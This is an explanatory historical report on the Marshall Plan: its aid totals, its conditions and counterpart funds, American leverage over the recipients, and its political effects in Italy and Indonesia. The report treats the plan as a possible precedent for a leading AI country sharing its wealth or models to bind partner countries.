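# The Marshall Plan as a precedent for sharing AI wealth to bind partners

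## What was the Marshall Plan, and why is it compared with sharing AI?

The Marshall Plan was a programme of American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. Its official name was the European Recovery Program (ERP), but the press named it after George C. Marshall, the Secretary of State who proposed it. Between April 1948 and June 1952, the United States provided sixteen countries with about $13.3 billion in aid, mostly food, fuel, raw materials and machinery. About nine-tenths of the aid was a gift. In *The Marshall Plan*, the Congressional Research Service puts the total at $143 billion in 2017 dollars.

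Most of the recipients ended up in a military alliance with the United States. Politicians have since called for Marshall Plans for Central America, the former Soviet Union, the environment, Iraq, Greece and the countries hit by Ebola. The Congressional Research Service observes that they usually have the plan's success or size in mind, not its details. Recently, some writers and officials have called for a similar plan for AI, in which a country that leads in AI would share its gains with other countries to keep them as partners.

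### Europe in 1947 and the dollar gap

Marshall thought Europe's ruined cities were probably a less serious problem than its economic disruption. By 1947 factories in many European countries were producing as much as before the war, though not in Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands or western Germany. The countries that had recovered had done so by using up stocks and selling foreign assets, and both were running out. Farms still produced less than in 1938, and trade between European countries had stalled.

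In the speech that launched the plan, reprinted in the Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*, Marshall explained part of the food shortage. Town industries were making too few goods that farmers wanted to buy, and farmers distrusted the currency. So they stopped selling grain, fed more of it to their animals and turned fields over to grazing. The cities went hungry, and governments imported food with foreign currency they needed for rebuilding.

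Most of that food and much of the coal and machinery had to come from America, where sellers wanted to be paid in dollars. Europe didn't have enough dollars, and this shortage was called the dollar gap.

An imaginary country has good textile mills but worn-out looms. Before the war, it bought coal for the mills from a neighbour and paid in cloth. Now the neighbour has no coal to spare, so the country must buy coal from the United States, along with new looms and wheat to feed its weavers. The bill for the year is $200 million. Its neighbours would still buy the cloth, but they pay in their own currencies, which no American coal exporter will take. The country earns $100 million from sales to America and covers the rest from its gold reserves for about a year. Then the gold runs out, the coal stops coming and the mills close, which leaves even less cloth to sell. Printing more of its own money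 does not help. A dollar loan helps for a while, but the country must repay it in dollars too.

The invented figures are close to the real ones. In 1948 the countries in the programme exported only enough to pay for half of their imports. France closely resembled the example. According to the historian Frances Lynch, William Clayton, the State Department's senior economic official, saw a crisis coming there as early as March 1947. Britain and the British zone of Germany were cutting their coal exports, and wheat was running short in France and on the world market.

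On 28 May Clayton gave his colleagues figures for Europe as a whole, recorded in the State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*. Europe was running a dollar deficit of $5 billion that year just to maintain a minimum standard of living. It needed 30 million tons of American coal at $20 a ton delivered, or $600 million, and 12 million tons of grain at over $100 a ton, or at least $1.2 billion. Transport made up more than a fifth of the total cost. The Congressional Research Service puts the 1947 deficit at over $8 billion, but its figure includes gold as well as dollars and was compiled after the year ended.

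The United States was already aiding Europe before the Marshall Plan. Between July 1945 and December 1947 it provided roughly $11 billion, about two-thirds of it in loans and the rest in relief supplies. This aid kept people alive but did little to help Europe recover.

### From a speech to a programme

Marshall spoke at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. He asked the European countries to agree among themselves on what they needed and what they would do, and he offered American help in drafting a plan and support afterwards "so far as it may be practical for us to do so". He named no sum and presented no plan of his own. His staff had hinted to influential British contacts in Washington that something was coming. Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, heard a BBC report of the speech and contacted his French counterpart the next day.

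The two men arranged a meeting in Paris for 17 June and invited the Soviet Union, whose foreign minister walked out on 2 July. On 12 July sixteen nations opened a larger conference there and formed the Committee of European Economic Co-operation (CEEC), which drew up Europe's joint request for aid. Its members expected a combined deficit of about $29 billion with the dollar countries over four years. In their report, signed on 22 September, they asked the United States to cover about $19 billion of it and hoped for another $3 billion from the World Bank and other lenders.

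France, Italy and Austria could not wait that long, so Congress voted them $522 million in December to get through the winter. Two days after signing that bill, President Harry Truman asked for the full programme, which was expected to cost $17 billion. He had to win over a sceptical Republican Congress, and he signed the resulting law on 3 April 1948. Congress authorised only the first year's money, $5.3 billion, so the administration had to ask again each year.

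Two bodies ran the programme. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) was a new American agency under Paul Hoffman, the president of the car maker Studebaker. It had a regional office of 600 people in Paris and a mission in each recipient country. The recipients founded their own standing body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). Each year, every government sent the OEEC its requests, and the OEEC recommended to the ECA how to divide the aid. Because the total shrank each year, the members argued over their shares until they agreed on a formula. The OEEC outlived the plan and became the OECD in 1961.

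The Korean War ended the programme early. In September 1950 the ECA told the Europeans that a growing part of the aid would go to rearmament. It suspended aid to Britain that December, and Ireland, Sweden and Portugal left the programme in the following months. Congress had set June 1952 as the limit, but a new Mutual Security Agency replaced the ECA at the end of 1951. Many historians treat that as the programme's end, while others use June 1952. Estimates of the total aid range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion because they use different end dates and include different related programmes.

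### Who received the money, and what it bought

The usual figure of $13.3 billion comes from the American government's aid agency and covers April 1948 to June 1952. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the breakdown:

| Recipient | Aid in millions of dollars at the time |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,189.8 |
| France | 2,713.6 |
| Italy | 1,508.8 |
| West Germany | 1,390.6 |
| Netherlands | 1,083.5 |
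| Greece | 706.7 |
| Austria | 677.8 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 559.3 |
| Denmark | 273.0 |
| Norway | 255.3 |
| Turkey | 225.1 |
| Ireland | 147.5 |
| Sweden | 107.3 |
| Portugal | 51.2 |
| Iceland | 29.3 |
| Regional programmes | 407.0 |
| Total | 13,325.8 |

Five countries received about three-quarters of the Marshall Plan aid that went to individual states. Britain, a victor in the war, received the most, and West Germany, a defeated enemy, came fourth, just behind Italy.

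Some accounts list sixteen recipients and others seventeen. The table has sixteen, counting Belgium and Luxembourg separately, but they differ slightly from the sixteen countries that met in Paris. Switzerland signed the CEEC report but is not among the recipients, while western Germany, which had no government of its own in 1947, did not sign and joined later. Adding West Germany to the sixteen signatories gives seventeen. So does adding Trieste instead, a disputed Adriatic port that was then a separate territory and that Congress made eligible for aid in its own right.

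Loans were a small part of the aid, about $1.1 billion compared with $11.7 billion in grants by one estimate. George Kennan, the diplomat who headed the State Department's planning staff, had warned at the outset, in his May 1947 *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, against talking of loans where nobody could plausibly repay. Congress was less sure and reserved $1 billion for loans and guarantees in the first year. In 1949 it added only $150 million for loans, because Hoffman thought more dollar debt would widen the gap he was trying to close.

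Little cash crossed the Atlantic. A French importer, for example, ordered American wheat through normal trade channels and paid for it in francs. Because he had no dollars, the ECA paid the American seller. The French government had to set aside francs to match the grant in a counterpart fund, which it could spend only with American agreement.

Food, animal feed and fertiliser made up about half of the purchases in early 1948 but only 27% in 1949. Over the same period, raw materials and machinery rose from about 20% to about 50%. The later money also went into large projects, including power stations and steelworks. By mid-1951 there were 139 of these projects, with a total cost of $2.25 billion. The ECA paid $565 million of this and the Europeans paid the rest.

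A list published with Bland's essay *Marshall and the "Plan"* shows how varied the smaller projects were. The ECA paid for $50 million of tuberculosis medicine and for equipment for a hospital ship to serve Portugal's cod fleet. It helped Ford's British company replace the machine tools it needed to build cars and tractors for export, and it put $6.5 million into a Scottish plant making industrial alcohol that Britain had been importing. The last two projects could help narrow the dollar gap, since Ford would earn foreign currency and the alcohol plant would save it.

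### What American officials wanted from it

The Marshall Plan's stated aim was recovery. In the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*, the U.S. Congress listed the specific goals as higher industrial and agricultural production, sound currencies and budgets, and more trade. Recipients were supposed to need no further extraordinary help by 1952, when the programme was due to end.

Fear of communism was behind this. Communist parties were large in France and Italy, and many in Washington expected hunger to bring them to power. Three months before the Harvard speech, Truman had promised American support to nations threatened by communism, a policy known as the Truman Doctrine. Marshall did not want his plan compared with it. According to Bland, he took up his deputy's suggestion to present aid as a material or technological problem. In the speech he accordingly described a policy "directed not against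 any country or doctrine". A few sentences later, though, he promised American opposition to any party that sought to prolong misery for political profit, which French and Italian listeners could take to mean their communist parties. The language was blunter in private, where Kennan wanted guarantees against communist sabotage of the programme and the means to cut off aid at once if those guarantees proved worthless.

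Western Europe needed German coal, especially from the Ruhr, and Clayton was ready to have the United States take over the mines there because he thought the British had failed to run them. But German armies had occupied most of the neighbouring countries only a few years before, and the CEEC governments disagreed widely about what role Germany should have. Kennan proposed in the same memorandum that western Germany should contribute as much as possible to recovery and that the aid should encourage some political association of western European states. Together, these proposals offered the neighbours a kind of bargain in which Germany would revive, but within a joint programme that benefited them too. One historian, John Gimbel, even argues that the plan grew out of American efforts to get around French, rather than Soviet, obstruction in Germany.

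The United States had benefited from a large home market with no internal trade barriers, and members of Congress believed that Europe could do the same. In 1949 they made the unification of Europe an explicit aim of American policy. Self-interest also played a part. Clayton warned his colleagues that a European collapse would cut American exports and lead to a depression at home.

Congress did not list support for American foreign policy among the plan's purposes. Aid was to depend on the recipients' continued cooperation with one another. There was still a hope of winning them over, which Kennan expressed in a secret memorandum in the summer of 1947, after the speech. *Certain Aspects of the European Recovery Problem from the U.S. Standpoint* (2015), on the public diplomacy blog MountainRunner.us, quotes the memorandum. Kennan wrote that much of the plan's value would lie in its psychological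 and political effects, and he looked for European confidence in "a future marked by close association with the Western Powers". He also thought that saying so in public would spoil the effect, because Europeans had to believe in the economic programme for its own sake.

### The idea carried over to AI

This report tests a general version of Kennan's hope. A country well ahead of the others shares some of its wealth with them, and in return they align with it, meaning that they side with it in disputes, coordinate their policies with its own and keep their distance from its rival. (AI researchers use "align" differently, to mean getting a system to do what people intend.) The exchange need not be written into a contract. Recipients can align because they are grateful, because they depend on the next delivery, or because they grow richer inside the leader's system than they would outside it.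 The Marshall Plan counts as evidence for this idea only if the aid itself caused some of Western Europe's alignment with the United States. Western Europe had its own reasons to fear the Soviet Union and might have leaned towards Washington without any aid.

A country that leads in AI could share money, much as the United States did, or it could share the technology. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets by training it on data. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. With hosted access, people abroad use a model that stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can monitor the use or cut it off, much as the ECA could withhold the next shipment of wheat. An open-weight model is more like a finished power station. Its developer has published the parameters, so anyone with the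 hardware can run it and the developer cannot recall it.

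## What conditions came with the money?

American officials set conditions before Congress had approved any money. While the CEEC was drafting its report in the summer of 1947, the State Department worried that the sixteen governments would submit little more than a shopping list. According to the Congressional Research Service, it set six terms for accepting the report. The Europeans had to commit to production programmes, begin stabilising their finances at once, show more determination to lower trade barriers, look for dollars from other sources such as the World Bank, accept joint responsibility for the results, and set up a permanent organisation. Their final report contained all six commitments.

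In the Foreign Assistance Act of 1948, Congress also required each country to sign a separate agreement with the United States. It listed ten subjects for these agreements, from the national budget to raw materials. The ECA could send aid without an agreement for only the first three months, so governments had until early July to sign.

### What each recipient promised

American officials negotiated a common text in Washington with a small group representing the OEEC countries, and each country then signed its own version. France signed on 28 June 1948. The United Nations Treaty Series prints the result, the *Economic Cooperation Agreement between the United States of America and France* (1948). These were the main French promises and the limits on them:

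| Subject | What France promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Currency and budget | To stabilise the franc, keep a valid exchange rate and balance the budget as soon as practicable | "Best endeavors" only; short-term deficits allowed |
| Trade | To work with other recipients to reduce trade barriers, and to act against cartels that hampered recovery | France chose the measures against cartels and acted only after an investigation |
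| Joint programme | To stay active in the OEEC and try to meet the production targets set there | France was itself a member of the OEEC |
| Raw materials | To help the United States obtain materials it lacked, and to negotiate equal access for American companies | France's own needs, stocks and commercial exports came first |
| Reporting | To send quarterly accounts, details of projects and information about the economy | No details of minor projects or confidential business information |
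| Publicity | To publicise the programme's aims and progress and publish quarterly accounts | None |
| American mission | To receive an ECA mission and give it information and diplomatic privileges | The United States would try to limit the number of officials with full privileges |
| Property claims | To let the International Court of Justice settle claims by Americans whose property French measures had damaged | Claimants had to try the French courts first; French citizens had the same right against the United States |

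France also promised to look for dollar assets that its citizens held in the United States and put them to use, though it did not have to sell them. Congress wanted countries that were due to receive German machinery as reparations to leave it in western Germany if it would do more for recovery there. The ECA was to ask the Secretary of State to persuade them.

Most of these promises were vague. The agreement set no exchange rate, maximum deficit or schedule of tariff cuts. Sir Stafford Cripps, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, stressed the freedom this gave the government when he presented Britain's version to Parliament. He told members that the government was "the sole judge" of how to use its best endeavours, and that Britain was already doing most of what the agreement required (Hansard, 1948).

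Some members of Parliament had expected harsher conditions. Hansard's *European Recovery Programme Negotiations* records that during the talks a backbencher named Platts-Mills claimed the American draft would give the ECA's Administrator power over sterling's exchange rate and British tariffs. The government refused to comment while negotiations continued. The text Cripps presented left Britain in control of both the exchange rate and tariffs.

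Britain also won a dispute over trade with Allied-occupied countries. The Americans wanted recipients to grant these countries most-favoured-nation treatment, which means charging their goods no higher tariffs than those of any other trading partner. British industry feared Japanese competition. According to a telegram in U.S. State Department files (1948), Britain strongly opposed the proposal with French support, while most other recipients were willing to accept it. Britain eventually agreed to exchange such treatment with the western zones of Germany and with Trieste for two and a half years, but the agreement did not cover Japan or Korea.

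The Americans kept a good deal of control all the same. France accepted aid under the terms of the Act and of any later amendments, so Congress could change the terms without a new French signature. Congress had also ruled out promising any particular country a set amount. The British government similarly limited its own commitment, pledging in a letter printed in Hansard's *Marshall Aid Exchange of Letters* to carry out the Act's requirements for as long as the aid continued.

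None of the ten subjects was foreign policy, and the agreements did not require a recipient to join an alliance, vote with the United States at the United Nations or keep communists out of its government. Even the publicity clause concerned the "joint program" and the sense of common effort it was meant to create, and did not mention gratitude to America. This suited Kennan's view that the political benefits would come more easily if nobody announced them.

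### How counterpart funds worked

The ECA's largest practical power under the agreements was over the recipients' own currencies. In an invented example, a French flour mill needs American wheat that costs $1 million, including freight. The ECA approves the purchase and gives an American bank a letter of commitment, a promise to repay whatever the bank pays the seller. The mill orders the wheat from an exporter in New York and pays the French government 300 million francs, at an invented rate of 300 francs to the dollar. The exporter ships the wheat, shows the bank its invoice and shipping papers, and receives $1 million.

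The United States then notifies the French government of the cost, and the government must deposit 300 million francs in a special account at the Bank of France. It owes the full amount even if it sold the wheat to the mill at a loss to keep bread cheap. If France had bought the wheat with a loan instead of receiving it as a gift, it would owe no deposit, since it would have to repay the dollars.

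Of those 300 million francs, 5%, or 15 million, goes to the American government to spend in France. The other 285 million still belong to France. The French government proposes how to use them, and the United States can approve or reject its proposals but cannot spend the money itself. Congress also had to approve the use of any money left in the account in June 1952.

This veto concerned inflation as well as individual projects. When the mill pays for its wheat, 300 million francs leave circulation and the shops have more bread to sell, which helps to hold prices down. If the government then spends 285 million on a dam, the builders spend their wages and the pressure on prices returns. If it instead repays a debt to the Bank of France, the francs stay out of circulation. So before approving the dam, the ECA had to look at the whole French budget and judge whether France could afford more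 spending.

The veto alone could not stop a determined government from spending its own money. A government that could not get at its 285 million francs could borrow the same amount from its central bank and build the dam anyway. Borrowing would have undermined its promise to stabilise the currency, and the ECA could have held that against the country when dividing up the next year's aid.

By the end of 1951, governments had about $8.6 billion in counterpart funds available, and the ECA had approved the use of about $7.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that about $4.8 billion of this was for investment and $2 billion for reducing debt. Of the investment money, 39% went to electricity, transport and communications, 16% to manufacturing, 14% to agriculture, 12% to low-cost housing, and 10% to coal mining and similar industries. France, West Germany and Italy (with Trieste)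 accounted for 80% of the counterpart funds that went into production, and France used the most.

### What the American share paid for

The 5% share first covered the ECA's local expenses, such as the running costs of its missions. The Americans also used it to buy raw materials that the United States lacked and to develop new sources of them. By August 1951 they had committed more than $160 million, about half to purchases and half to development. Much of it went to European colonies. The ECA supported nickel mining in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, and bauxite mining in Jamaica, then a British colony. It also supported chromite mining in Turkey.

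The agreements covered the colonies too. France's agreement listed territories from Tunisia to Indochina. Britain's colonies could decide whether to join, but if the more important ones refused, the United States could reconsider its aid to Britain.

Another part of the 5% was spent secretly. Historians of the CIA have documented that its covert-action office, founded in 1948, drew on the American share of counterpart funds to pay for anti-communist activity in Europe. The money was already in local currency and under American control, so the office could spend it without asking Congress for a separate appropriation or exchanging dollars.

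### Pressure on France, Britain and Italy

The ECA had its best opportunity to use counterpart funds as leverage in France, because the French government was relying on the money to modernise its industry. Each month the ECA's Paris mission reviewed the economy and asked Washington whether it could release more. In a telegram on 26 August 1949, the head of the mission, Barry Bingham (1949), recommended releasing 27 billion francs for investment and reconstruction in September, although he reported pressure on prices and judged that French measures had been inadequate. He wanted an answer within three days.

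According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, the ECA in Washington suggested on 1 September that the mission use counterpart funds to induce the French to re-examine their projects and choose more productive ones. It also wanted France to spend more on raising farm output. Bingham replied a week later that he shared these goals, but that getting French agreement was very complex and persuasion might be the best approach. The mission had little to gain from refusing to release the funds, because that would have held up investment the ECA itself wanted.

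The ECA had even less leverage in Britain than in France, although Britain received more aid than any other country. The British expected new spending from the counterpart fund to cause inflation, so they used the money to reduce government debt. Cripps had described this plan to Parliament before Britain signed the agreement. This left the ECA with no projects to approve or delay. The Congressional Research Service concludes that American influence was considerable where counterpart paid for capital projects and small where it only retired debt.

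Italy's problem was the opposite of France's. Its ministers put a stable lira first and held back spending, while American officials wanted them to invest more. The ECA threatened Italy with a loss of aid for not adopting the programmes it recommended. The ECA could thus demand restraint in one country and more spending in another under the same promise to restore sound finances.

The ECA went further with weaker governments. In April 1950 it withheld aid to force domestic action from Greece, which had just been through a civil war and depended heavily on American support. In West Germany, still under Allied occupation, the ECA mission reportedly held back aid until the national railway agreed to balance its budget.

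The recipients also put pressure on one another. The OEEC recommended how to divide the aid, so each government had to defend its plans to others that wanted part of the same money. The ECA also offered an incentive through what it called conditional grants. Belgium, for example, could receive some of its dollars only if it set aside Belgian francs for its neighbours. A French firm could then buy Belgian steel without paying in dollars, so the same American grant helped two countries.

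### Rules for American ships, farmers and companies

Congress required the ECA to ship at least half the tonnage of goods bought in the United States on American vessels, if such vessels were available at market rates. Freight came out of the aid, so recipients got fewer goods for the same money whenever an American ship cost more than a foreign one. France would also have saved dollars by using French ships.

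The purchase rules helped American farmers and millers. If the United States had a surplus of a farm product, the ECA generally had to buy it there. It could make exceptions when American supplies ran short or when one recipient had the product and another needed it. The Secretary of Agriculture could pay up to half the price of such surpluses. The purchase requirement could conflict with a recipient's own trade. In 1949 the British government wanted to buy Canadian wheat with its aid dollars, and it planned to raise the matter with Hoffman because it might lose that option if the United States declared wheat a surplus.

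Congress also wanted at least a quarter of the American wheat it gave away to be shipped as flour. This gave American millers work and left the bran from milling for American livestock. France had its own mills and needed animal feed, so it would have gained more from whole grain.

Other rules protected American consumers, sometimes at the expense of American exporters. The ECA had to buy oil outside the United States as far as possible because oil was scarce, and it was supposed to discourage Europeans from installing oil-burning equipment when they could use other fuels. It also had to avoid purchases that would cause shortages for Americans.

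Congress offered American companies a guarantee that they could convert profits from approved European investments into dollars. It also covered newspapers, films and other "informational media", up to $15 million in the first year. Few companies used it, and by June 1952 the guarantees covered only $31.4 million of industrial investment.

### Limits on trade with the East

Section 117(d) of the Act restricted recipients' use of American aid to get around American bans on exports to the Soviet bloc. If the United States refused to sell a certain machine tool to Poland for security reasons, and a British manufacturer asked the ECA for American steel to fill a Polish order for the same tool, the ECA had to refuse the steel as far as practicable. This applied even though Britain had not agreed to stop trading with Poland.

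Under another section, if recipients needed a product that was in short supply, American officials could not license its export from the United States to the rest of Europe unless they found that the sale was in the national interest.

These rules worked against another aim of the programme. Western Europe could save dollars by trading its manufactured goods for coal, grain and timber from the East. Each eastern supplier it lost could mean buying more from America, which would widen the dollar gap. The Act also called for more trade, both among the recipients and with countries outside the programme.

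Section 117(d) covered only goods made with American supplies. To control other sales, the United States and several western European governments created a committee called CoCom, which began work in Paris around the start of 1950. Its members agreed on lists of strategic goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and decided by consensus, so European governments that wanted shorter lists could hold out for them.

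Congress wanted a stronger threat, so in the Battle Act of October 1951 it required the United States to cut off aid to any country that knowingly allowed strategic goods to reach the Soviet bloc. The president could make exceptions for goods other than arms and atomic materials if ending the aid would harm American security. Truman used this power to continue aid to European allies.

### Which threats were credible?

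A threat to end all aid was the hardest to believe, because cutting off France or Italy could have helped the communists win there, which Washington feared. The aid was also small compared with the recipients' total resources, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts conclude it gave the United States little control over domestic policy. The United States made little progress on exchange rates, which governments guarded closely, but many analysts think it had more success on less sensitive matters.

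The Act gave the ECA ways to avoid an all-out dispute with a recipient country. The Administrator had to end aid to a country that broke its agreement, including supplies scheduled but not yet delivered, unless another remedy would work better. He could also consider a country's record when deciding how much aid to give it. An ambassador who thought an ECA mission's pressure would damage American foreign policy could take the matter to Washington.

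Smaller penalties were easier to carry out. Delaying a month's counterpart funds or rejecting one power station would annoy a government without bringing it down, and the ECA could approve the money later. The ECA could also point to Congress, which voted on the aid every year and had fewer reasons than the diplomats to protect a particular European cabinet. Threats mattered more to countries with few other sources of money, such as Greece. The Dutch faced a threat over their colonial war in Indonesia.

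The economists J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen (1991) argue in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* that the conditions mattered more than the money. They credit this partly to American threats, but also to the many governments that already wanted freer markets and stable prices and were given room to act by the aid. In those countries, the conditions could work without a threat that the United States would have hesitated to carry out.

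French governments grew bolder after the Marshall Plan ended. The United States still gave France aid, and France still had to deposit francs, but France now insisted on spending them as it wished. It mixed the francs with its other funds and only later assigned suitable sums to particular projects to satisfy the Americans.

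## Did the aid bind Western Europe to American policy?

None of the agreements that recipients signed in 1948 obliged them to follow American foreign policy. Washington mainly wanted them, as a group, to combine their economies, so that Western Europe would have one large market and could take West Germany back without fearing it. The Europeans lowered trade barriers and built a payments system, but they refused the customs union and strong central body that American officials had hoped for. In 1948 the United States also used aid to press for particular political results in an Italian election and a Dutch colonial war.

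### The OEEC and the division of aid

Five days after his Harvard speech, Marshall wrote to Senator Arthur Vandenberg that the United States did not intend to impose any particular form of political or economic association on Europe, according to an essay in The American Interest that quotes the letter. Even so, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) hoped that the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) would grow into a planning body. For example, two neighbouring countries that each wanted dollars for a new steelworks might agree to build only one between them after seeing each other's plans.

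In the summer of 1948 a committee of four officials, from Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, questioned every delegation and proposed how to divide the first full year's aid. Governments had rarely let their neighbours examine their finances this closely. But by the end of the year the OEEC had found that its members' plans were incompatible, because together they expected to sell one another much more than they expected to buy from one another. It could not correct this because it acted only when all its members agreed.

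In 1949 there was less aid, and the OEEC's members could not agree on how to divide it. They asked Baron Snoy, the Belgian who chaired their council of officials, and Robert Marjolin, the OEEC's French secretary-general, to work out the shares. The following year, governments based the division on the same percentages, so they had less need to defend their plans to one another.

American officials also wanted a well-known politician to run the OEEC, preferably Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium. Britain objected to giving anyone that much authority. In early 1950 the members settled on Dirk Stikker, the Dutch foreign minister, with the modest title of political conciliator. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist quoted in The American Interest, later argued that Britain would never have joined the programme if it had meant transferring power to a supranational agency.

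### Trade targets and the European Payments Union

Hoffman, the head of the ECA, pushed harder on trade. In October 1949 he told the OEEC council that Europe needed a single large market, free of import quotas and eventually of tariffs. Within days the council agreed that each member would lift its quotas on half its private imports from the others by mid-December. It later raised the target to 60% and then 75%.

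These percentages left governments some room. A country that imported $100 million of goods from other members in 1948 had to lift quotas on $50 million worth of those goods, and it could start with goods its own industries did not make. Government purchases, which included much of Britain's food, did not count. Tariffs stayed as they were. Between early 1951 and early 1952, West Germany, Britain and France brought quotas back when they ran short of foreign currency. Still, by The American Interest's figures, by 1951 members had removed three-quarters of the quotas they had promised to deal with, and trade within Europe had almost doubled in volume since 1947.

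Governments kept quotas partly because they could not pay each other. In *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check* (2011), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts explains that because currencies were inconvertible, a country could not use a surplus with one neighbour to cover a deficit with another. Trade between any two countries therefore shrank until imports matched exports.

Suppose that in one month France runs a $10 million trade deficit with West Germany, West Germany runs a $10 million deficit with the Netherlands, and the Netherlands runs a $6 million deficit with France. France earns guilders from the Dutch, but the Germans will not accept them. So each country owes a neighbour gold or dollars, $26 million in all, and is tempted to cut its imports instead.

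The European Payments Union (EPU), which began work in 1950, added up these balances every month. In the example, France owes West Germany $10 million and the Dutch owe France $6 million, so France owes the union $4 million. West Germany owes as much as it is due, so it pays nothing. The Dutch are due $10 million and owe $6 million, so the union owes them $4 million. France is now the only one of the three with a debt to pay.

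France did not have to pay all of that at once, because each member had a credit line based on its trade. The union lent a member the full amount of a small debt, but as the debt grew, the member had to pay a rising share in gold or dollars, which gave it a reason to bring its trade back into balance. The United States gave the union $350 million of Marshall aid as working capital, since the union might have to pay creditors more gold than debtors had paid in.

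The EPU put American exporters at a disadvantage, because its members freed imports from one another while keeping quotas on goods they had to buy with dollars. The US Treasury disliked this, but the ECA accepted it to get Europeans trading with one another. By 1958, when the union closed, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts credits the EPU with much of the growth and with restoring West Germany as a supplier of machinery to its neighbours. He also points out that the Americans had planned a free-trade customs union and an early return to convertible currencies, but had to negotiate a less ambitious arrangement with Britain and France.

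### What Britain refused and France proposed

Members of a customs union drop tariffs among themselves and charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Britain charged lower tariffs on goods from Commonwealth countries, with which it traded more than with Western Europe, and a common tariff would have ended that preference. British ministers also wanted to keep control of sterling and their own economic planning. Britain joined a study group on a customs union in 1947 without making any commitment, and in 1949 the cabinet decided not to go so far into European cooperation that it could not withdraw.

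The United States could have threatened to cut Britain's aid, but Crafts thinks Britain's importance as an ally protected it. He also notes that the Americans made no serious attempt to stop the Labour government from nationalising industries.

By October 1949 Dean Acheson, who had succeeded Marshall as Secretary of State, had decided that France would have to take the lead. France had its own pressing problem, because its steelworks needed coke from the Ruhr and the Allied controls that secured it were weakening as West Germany regained its independence. On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a joint High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks. Britain stayed out because it would not commit in advance to accepting such an authority.

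The Schuman Plan went further than anything the OEEC had done, because governments gave up some power. But it was drafted by Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning agency, and a few colleagues, not by the Americans. Acheson heard of it only two days before the announcement and at first suspected a cartel. American officials then supported it. John McCloy, the US High Commissioner in West Germany, pressed the Ruhr firms to accept France's demand that the big coal and steel combines be broken up. He had that authority because the United States was still an occupying power, and he would have had it without Marshall aid.

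### The warning to Italian voters

Communists and Socialists sat in the Italian government until May 1947. According to *Taking Off the Gloves* (Miller, 1983), Marshall asked James Dunn, the American ambassador, on 1 May whether Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi could form a government without them and how much aid that would take. De Gasperi told Dunn that he could not govern without the Communists, but he had gathered from his own ambassador and two Republican senators that full American support depended on excluding them. By the end of the month he had formed a cabinet of Christian Democrats alone.

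Italy's next election was due on 18 April 1948, and early that year opinion polls predicted a Communist victory. On 15 March a reporter asked Michael McDermott, the State Department's press officer, about a story that the United States would announce an end to aid if the Communists won. McDermott said the government had made no such decision, but added that since the Italian Communists had said they did not want the programme, there would be "no further question of assistance from the United States" if they won. Dunn (1948) reported in *The Ambassador in Italy (Dunn) to the Secretary of State* that several Rome newspapers presented this as a threat to stop all aid, while *Unità*, the Communist daily, printed only McDermott's denial that a decision had been made.

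Carlo Sforza, the Italian foreign minister, suggested that Washington issue a clearer warning, and Dunn passed this on in a telegram of 19 March. Marshall gave such a warning the same day in a speech in California. He said that membership of the programme was voluntary, but that if Italians voted in a party hostile to it, Washington would treat the vote as a decision to leave. The Ashburton Guardian's *World Situation* (1948) reported him as saying that Italy would have "removed itself from the benefits".

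This threat was more believable than one to cut off a friendly government, because the aid would stop only if the Communists had already won. The left had to respond. *Unità* called it blackmail and said the Communist Party opposed the conditions of the aid, not the aid itself. Dunn also reported an editorial in the Socialist paper *Avanti* that promised continued friendship with America and closer ties with the East.

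Italy's Christian Democrats won 48.5% of the vote in April 1948. The Communists and Socialists, running together, won 31%, compared with about 40% for the two parties in 1946, although some Socialists had since left to form their own party. Voters had many reasons besides aid to turn against the left. The Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February, and the Catholic Church was campaigning against the Italian party. The United States secretly gave the left's opponents millions of dollars and, on 20 March, joined Britain and France in proposing to return Trieste to Italy. Marshall aid had barely begun because Truman had signed the Act only two weeks before the vote, though emergency food and fuel were arriving. Nobody has separated the effect of the aid warning from these other influences. A later draft policy paper by the National Security Council credits economic aid with only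 part of the result.

Italy's left soon recovered much of its support, and in 1953 the Communists and Socialists together won about 35% of the vote. But the 1948 election had kept them out of office, and De Gasperi's government took Italy into NATO in 1949.

### The Dutch war in Indonesia

Indonesian nationalists declared a republic in August 1945, and the Netherlands tried to regain control of its colony. Indonesia had generated almost 14% of Dutch national income before the war, according to a 1945 estimate. Prime Minister Louis Beel warned in April 1947 that the Netherlands would go bankrupt without Indonesia. Dutch troops attacked the republic that July, weeks after Marshall's offer of aid, and again on 18 December 1948, when they captured its leaders.

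By then Washington had come to favour the republic, which had put down a communist uprising in September. *American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule* recounts that the day before the second attack, Kennan told Marshall that Indonesia was probably the most crucial issue in the struggle with the Kremlin. The ECA had already slowed its aid to the colony. The Australian Embassy in Washington (1948) reported that the ECA had been approving over $5 million of supplies a week for the Indies but had approved none in December.

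On 22 December the ECA announced that it had suspended new approvals for the Indies, saying it could not tell whether supplies would reach the Indonesian people and help recovery. According to the Embassy, shipments under existing contracts would continue, and the announcement said that aid to the Netherlands was not affected. The ECA had already approved about $62 million of the $64 million set aside for the Indies, so the suspension held back roughly $2 million. Two days later the Australian ambassador asked whether Washington would also end aid to the Netherlands, but Washington continued it.

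In *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, the historian Pierre van der Eng (1988) concludes from Dutch and American records that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat in 1948 kept the Dutch from attacking.

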